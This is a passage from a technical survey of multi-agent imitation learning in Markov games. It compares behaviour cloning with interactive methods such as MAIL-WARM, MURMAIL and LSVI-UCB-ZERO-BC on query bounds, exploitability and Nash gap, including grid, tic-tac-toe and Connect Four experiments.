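2. For each state and each time step, invent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. Train the first player on it by reinforcement learning, and keep all the policies from the training run.
3. Play many new games in which the first player uses a randomly chosen policy from this collection, and record what the second expert does.
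4. Clone the second expert from these recordings.

The algorithm then swaps the roles to copy the first expert. The invented rewards are used only to make the first player visit every state it can reach, including those an exploiter might visit, and are unrelated to the real rewards.

The algorithm can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because an exploiter could hardly use them either. For the other states, Freihaut and colleagues show that no policy of the first player visits any state-action pair more than $2SAH$ times as often as the collected policies do on average. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, that is 400. This bound replaces $C_{\max}$, and since it doesn't depend on $\epsilon$, the number of queries stays of order $1/\epsilon^2$. Even a game with a single state can require that many, so the dependence on $\epsilon$ is the best possible here too.

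MAIL-WARM needs fewer queries than MURMAIL because its exploration rewards don't change with the learner's policy. It can do all its reinforcement learning at the start instead of in every iteration.

The published total, of order $H^7S^3A^3/\epsilon^2$, covers only the recordings in step 3. The expert also has to play in step 2, which takes on the order of $H^8S^4A^2/\epsilon$ further actions under the paper's settings. These actions are negligible when $\epsilon$ is very small, but with ten states, two actions, ten steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, they come to about five times the published total, ignoring constants and logarithms.

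Freihaut and colleagues compared the methods on a three-by-three grid where two players race to a goal in the corner. The first to arrive gets 1 and the other −1, and the game has 72 states, one for each pair of positions. They computed a Nash equilibrium to serve as the expert and repeated the experiment ten times. Cloning remained exploitable no matter how much data it had. It did somewhat better when the recordings came from a mixture of several equilibria, which covered more states. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both became less exploitable as they made more queries, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries.

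In a separate test on the three-state game, cloning got worse as the experts visited the coin game less often, although the first paper's coefficient for the experts stayed the same. This supports $C_{\max}$ as the better predictor. But $C_{\max}$ is hard to calculate even for the small grid, so a user usually can't check in advance whether cloning is safe.

### Games with too many states to visit

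All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are too large to be useful for a game like Connect Four. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) replaces the states with $d$ known features of each state and action. It assumes that, when the other players are experts, a player's rewards and transition probabilities are linear in its features.

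A learner can then apply data from one state to another with similar features. The matching concentrability coefficient, $C_\varphi$, is large only if a best response produces combinations of features that are rare in the recordings. It is never larger than $C_{\max}$ and may be finite even when $C_{\max}$ is infinite. If every state had the same features, $C_\varphi$ would take its lowest value, 1, but such features could only describe a game in which the next state never depends on the current state or the players' actions. Useful features therefore have to distinguish states while remaining similar across some of them.

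On the grid, Viano and colleagues tried cloning with three sets of features. The first had a separate feature for each of the 288 combinations of state and action, the second had 80 features based on similarities between the players' relative positions, and the third used a linear neural network with 262 features. With the first two sets, cloning fitted the recordings perfectly, but the learned policies remained exploitable. With the network's features, the Nash gap (here the largest gain any one player could make by deviating alone) fell to zero. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to whether cloning will succeed, since the smallest set failed and a much larger one worked.

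The interactive algorithm LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC avoids $C_\varphi$ by exploring first, as MAIL-WARM does. It does one exploration run per player, rather than training separately for every state and step, and adds a bonus for actions whose features are unlike those in the data so far. On the grid, it worked with both sets of features on which cloning had failed, and it learned faster with 80 features than with 288. It uses on the order of $H^7d^4B^4/\epsilon^2$ queries, where $B\ge1$ limits the size of the coefficients in the linear model. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but $d^4$ is about 41 million for 80 features, while MAIL-WARM's $S^3A^3$ is about 24 million for the same grid. The new bound is an improvement only for games with many more states than features.

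For larger games, Viano and colleagues built DQN-Explore-BC, a version that uses the last layer of a neural network as its features. It learned to play tic-tac-toe with almost no exploitability, while cloning with a neural network did not. In Connect Four, where they could not compute exploitability, they tested the learned policies by having them play first against opponents of different strengths. The experts in both games were perfect solvers.

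| Opponent | DQN-Explore-BC wins | Cloning wins |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 21% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 60% | 5% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 92% | 40% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

Exploration made a large difference at every level. But the first player can always force a win in Connect Four, so a perfect copy of the expert would have won every game. A policy that wins only 21% of its games against an opponent trained to beat it is still far from an equilibrium.

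### Comparing the requirements

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. In discounted games, $H$ stands for the effective length $1/(1-\gamma)$. The data are demonstrations for the methods that use fixed recordings, and expert queries for the others.

| Method | Requires | Expert data | Computation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Finite $C_{\max}$ | $H^4SA\,C_{\max}^2/\epsilon^2$ | Counting | Exploitability $\epsilon$ |
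| Cloning with linear features | Finite $C_\varphi$, linear game | $H^5dB^2C_\varphi^2/\epsilon^2$ | One maximum-likelihood fit per player | Nash gap $\epsilon$ |
| MALICE | Experts visit every state | Not calculated | Exponential in $S$ | Regret gap of order $\ell uH$ |
| BLADES | Queries | Not calculated | Exponential in $S$ | Regret gap of order $\ell uH$ |
| MAIL-BRO | Queries, best-response oracle | $H^4SA^2/\epsilon^4$ | Polynomial, plus oracle calls | Exploitability $\epsilon$ |
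| MURMAIL | Queries | $H^{12}S^4A^5/\epsilon^8$ | Polynomial | Exploitability $\epsilon$ |
| MAIL-WARM | Queries | $H^7S^3A^3/\epsilon^2$ | $2SH$ reinforcement learning runs | Exploitability $\epsilon$ |
| LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC | Queries, linear game | $H^7d^4B^4/\epsilon^2$ | One exploration run per player | Nash gap $\epsilon$ |

At $\epsilon=0.1$, the factor $1/\epsilon^2$ is 100, $1/\epsilon^4$ is 10,000 and $1/\epsilon^8$ is 100 million. The other factors matter just as much. With ten states, two actions, ten steps and $C_{\max}=10$, the bounds are 2 billion for cloning, 4 billion for MAIL-BRO, 8 trillion for MAIL-WARM and about $3\times10^{25}$ for MURMAIL. In a game of this size, cloning has a better bound than MAIL-WARM until $C_{\max}$ reaches several hundred. Queries are worthwhile mainly when an exploiter could reach states that the experts rarely or never visit.

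### What a known imitation error implies

A developer who has already trained a policy may know its imitation error and want to know how exploitable it could be. Let $\epsilon_{BC}$ be the average difference between a player's learned and expert action probabilities, summed over actions, in the states the experts visit, for the player with the largest difference. Bergerault and colleagues prove a simple bound for experts whose policies are dominant, meaning that each is a best response whatever the others do:

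$$\text{Nash gap}\;\le\;\frac{2n\,\epsilon_{BC}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With two players, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon_{BC}=0.001$, this is 0.4, compared with a largest possible gap of 20. No coverage assumption is necessary, because an exploiter can do no better than play the expert's own policy, which keeps the game close to the states in the data. But assuming dominance removes most of the strategic problem and excludes games like the crossing.

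For other games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term $\delta(\epsilon_{BC})$ to $2n\,\epsilon_{BC}$. This term is an upper bound on how much a player's best response can change, in the states the experts visit, when the other players' policies change by $\epsilon_{BC}$. If $\delta$ is 0.01 in the example, the bound on the gap rises to 1.4. If the best response can change completely, $\delta$ is 2 and the bound on the gap is about 200, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 20.

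Complete coverage does not prevent this. Bergerault and colleagues give a game in which the experts reach one state only after a long chain of others, so that state counts little toward the imitation error. A learned policy that is wrong only there has a tiny $\epsilon_{BC}$, yet the other player's best response changes everywhere. An entropy bonus should help, because it makes best responses change gradually.

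They also show that computing the smallest Nash gap possible at a given imitation error is PPAD-hard, even for a one-step game with two players and known payoffs. This result concerns the best case, so it doesn't rule out useful upper bounds for particular kinds of games.

Mean-field games avoid part of the difficulty, because one agent in a very large population cannot noticeably change what the others do. Copying errors can still build up if the agents respond to the state of the population, since a small error changes the population and the agents' response changes it again. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) studies games in which random shocks also affect the whole population at once. Its bound on exploitability after cloning contains the factor $(1+L_P+L_E)^H$, where $L_P$ and $L_E$ measure how strongly the transitions and the expert's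 policy respond to the population. If they add up to 0.1, the factor is about 14,000 after 100 steps. The bound grows only polynomially with $H$ for the type of error that adversarial imitation minimises. This gives adversarial training an advantage over cloning that Tang and colleagues did not find in their bounds for general Markov games.
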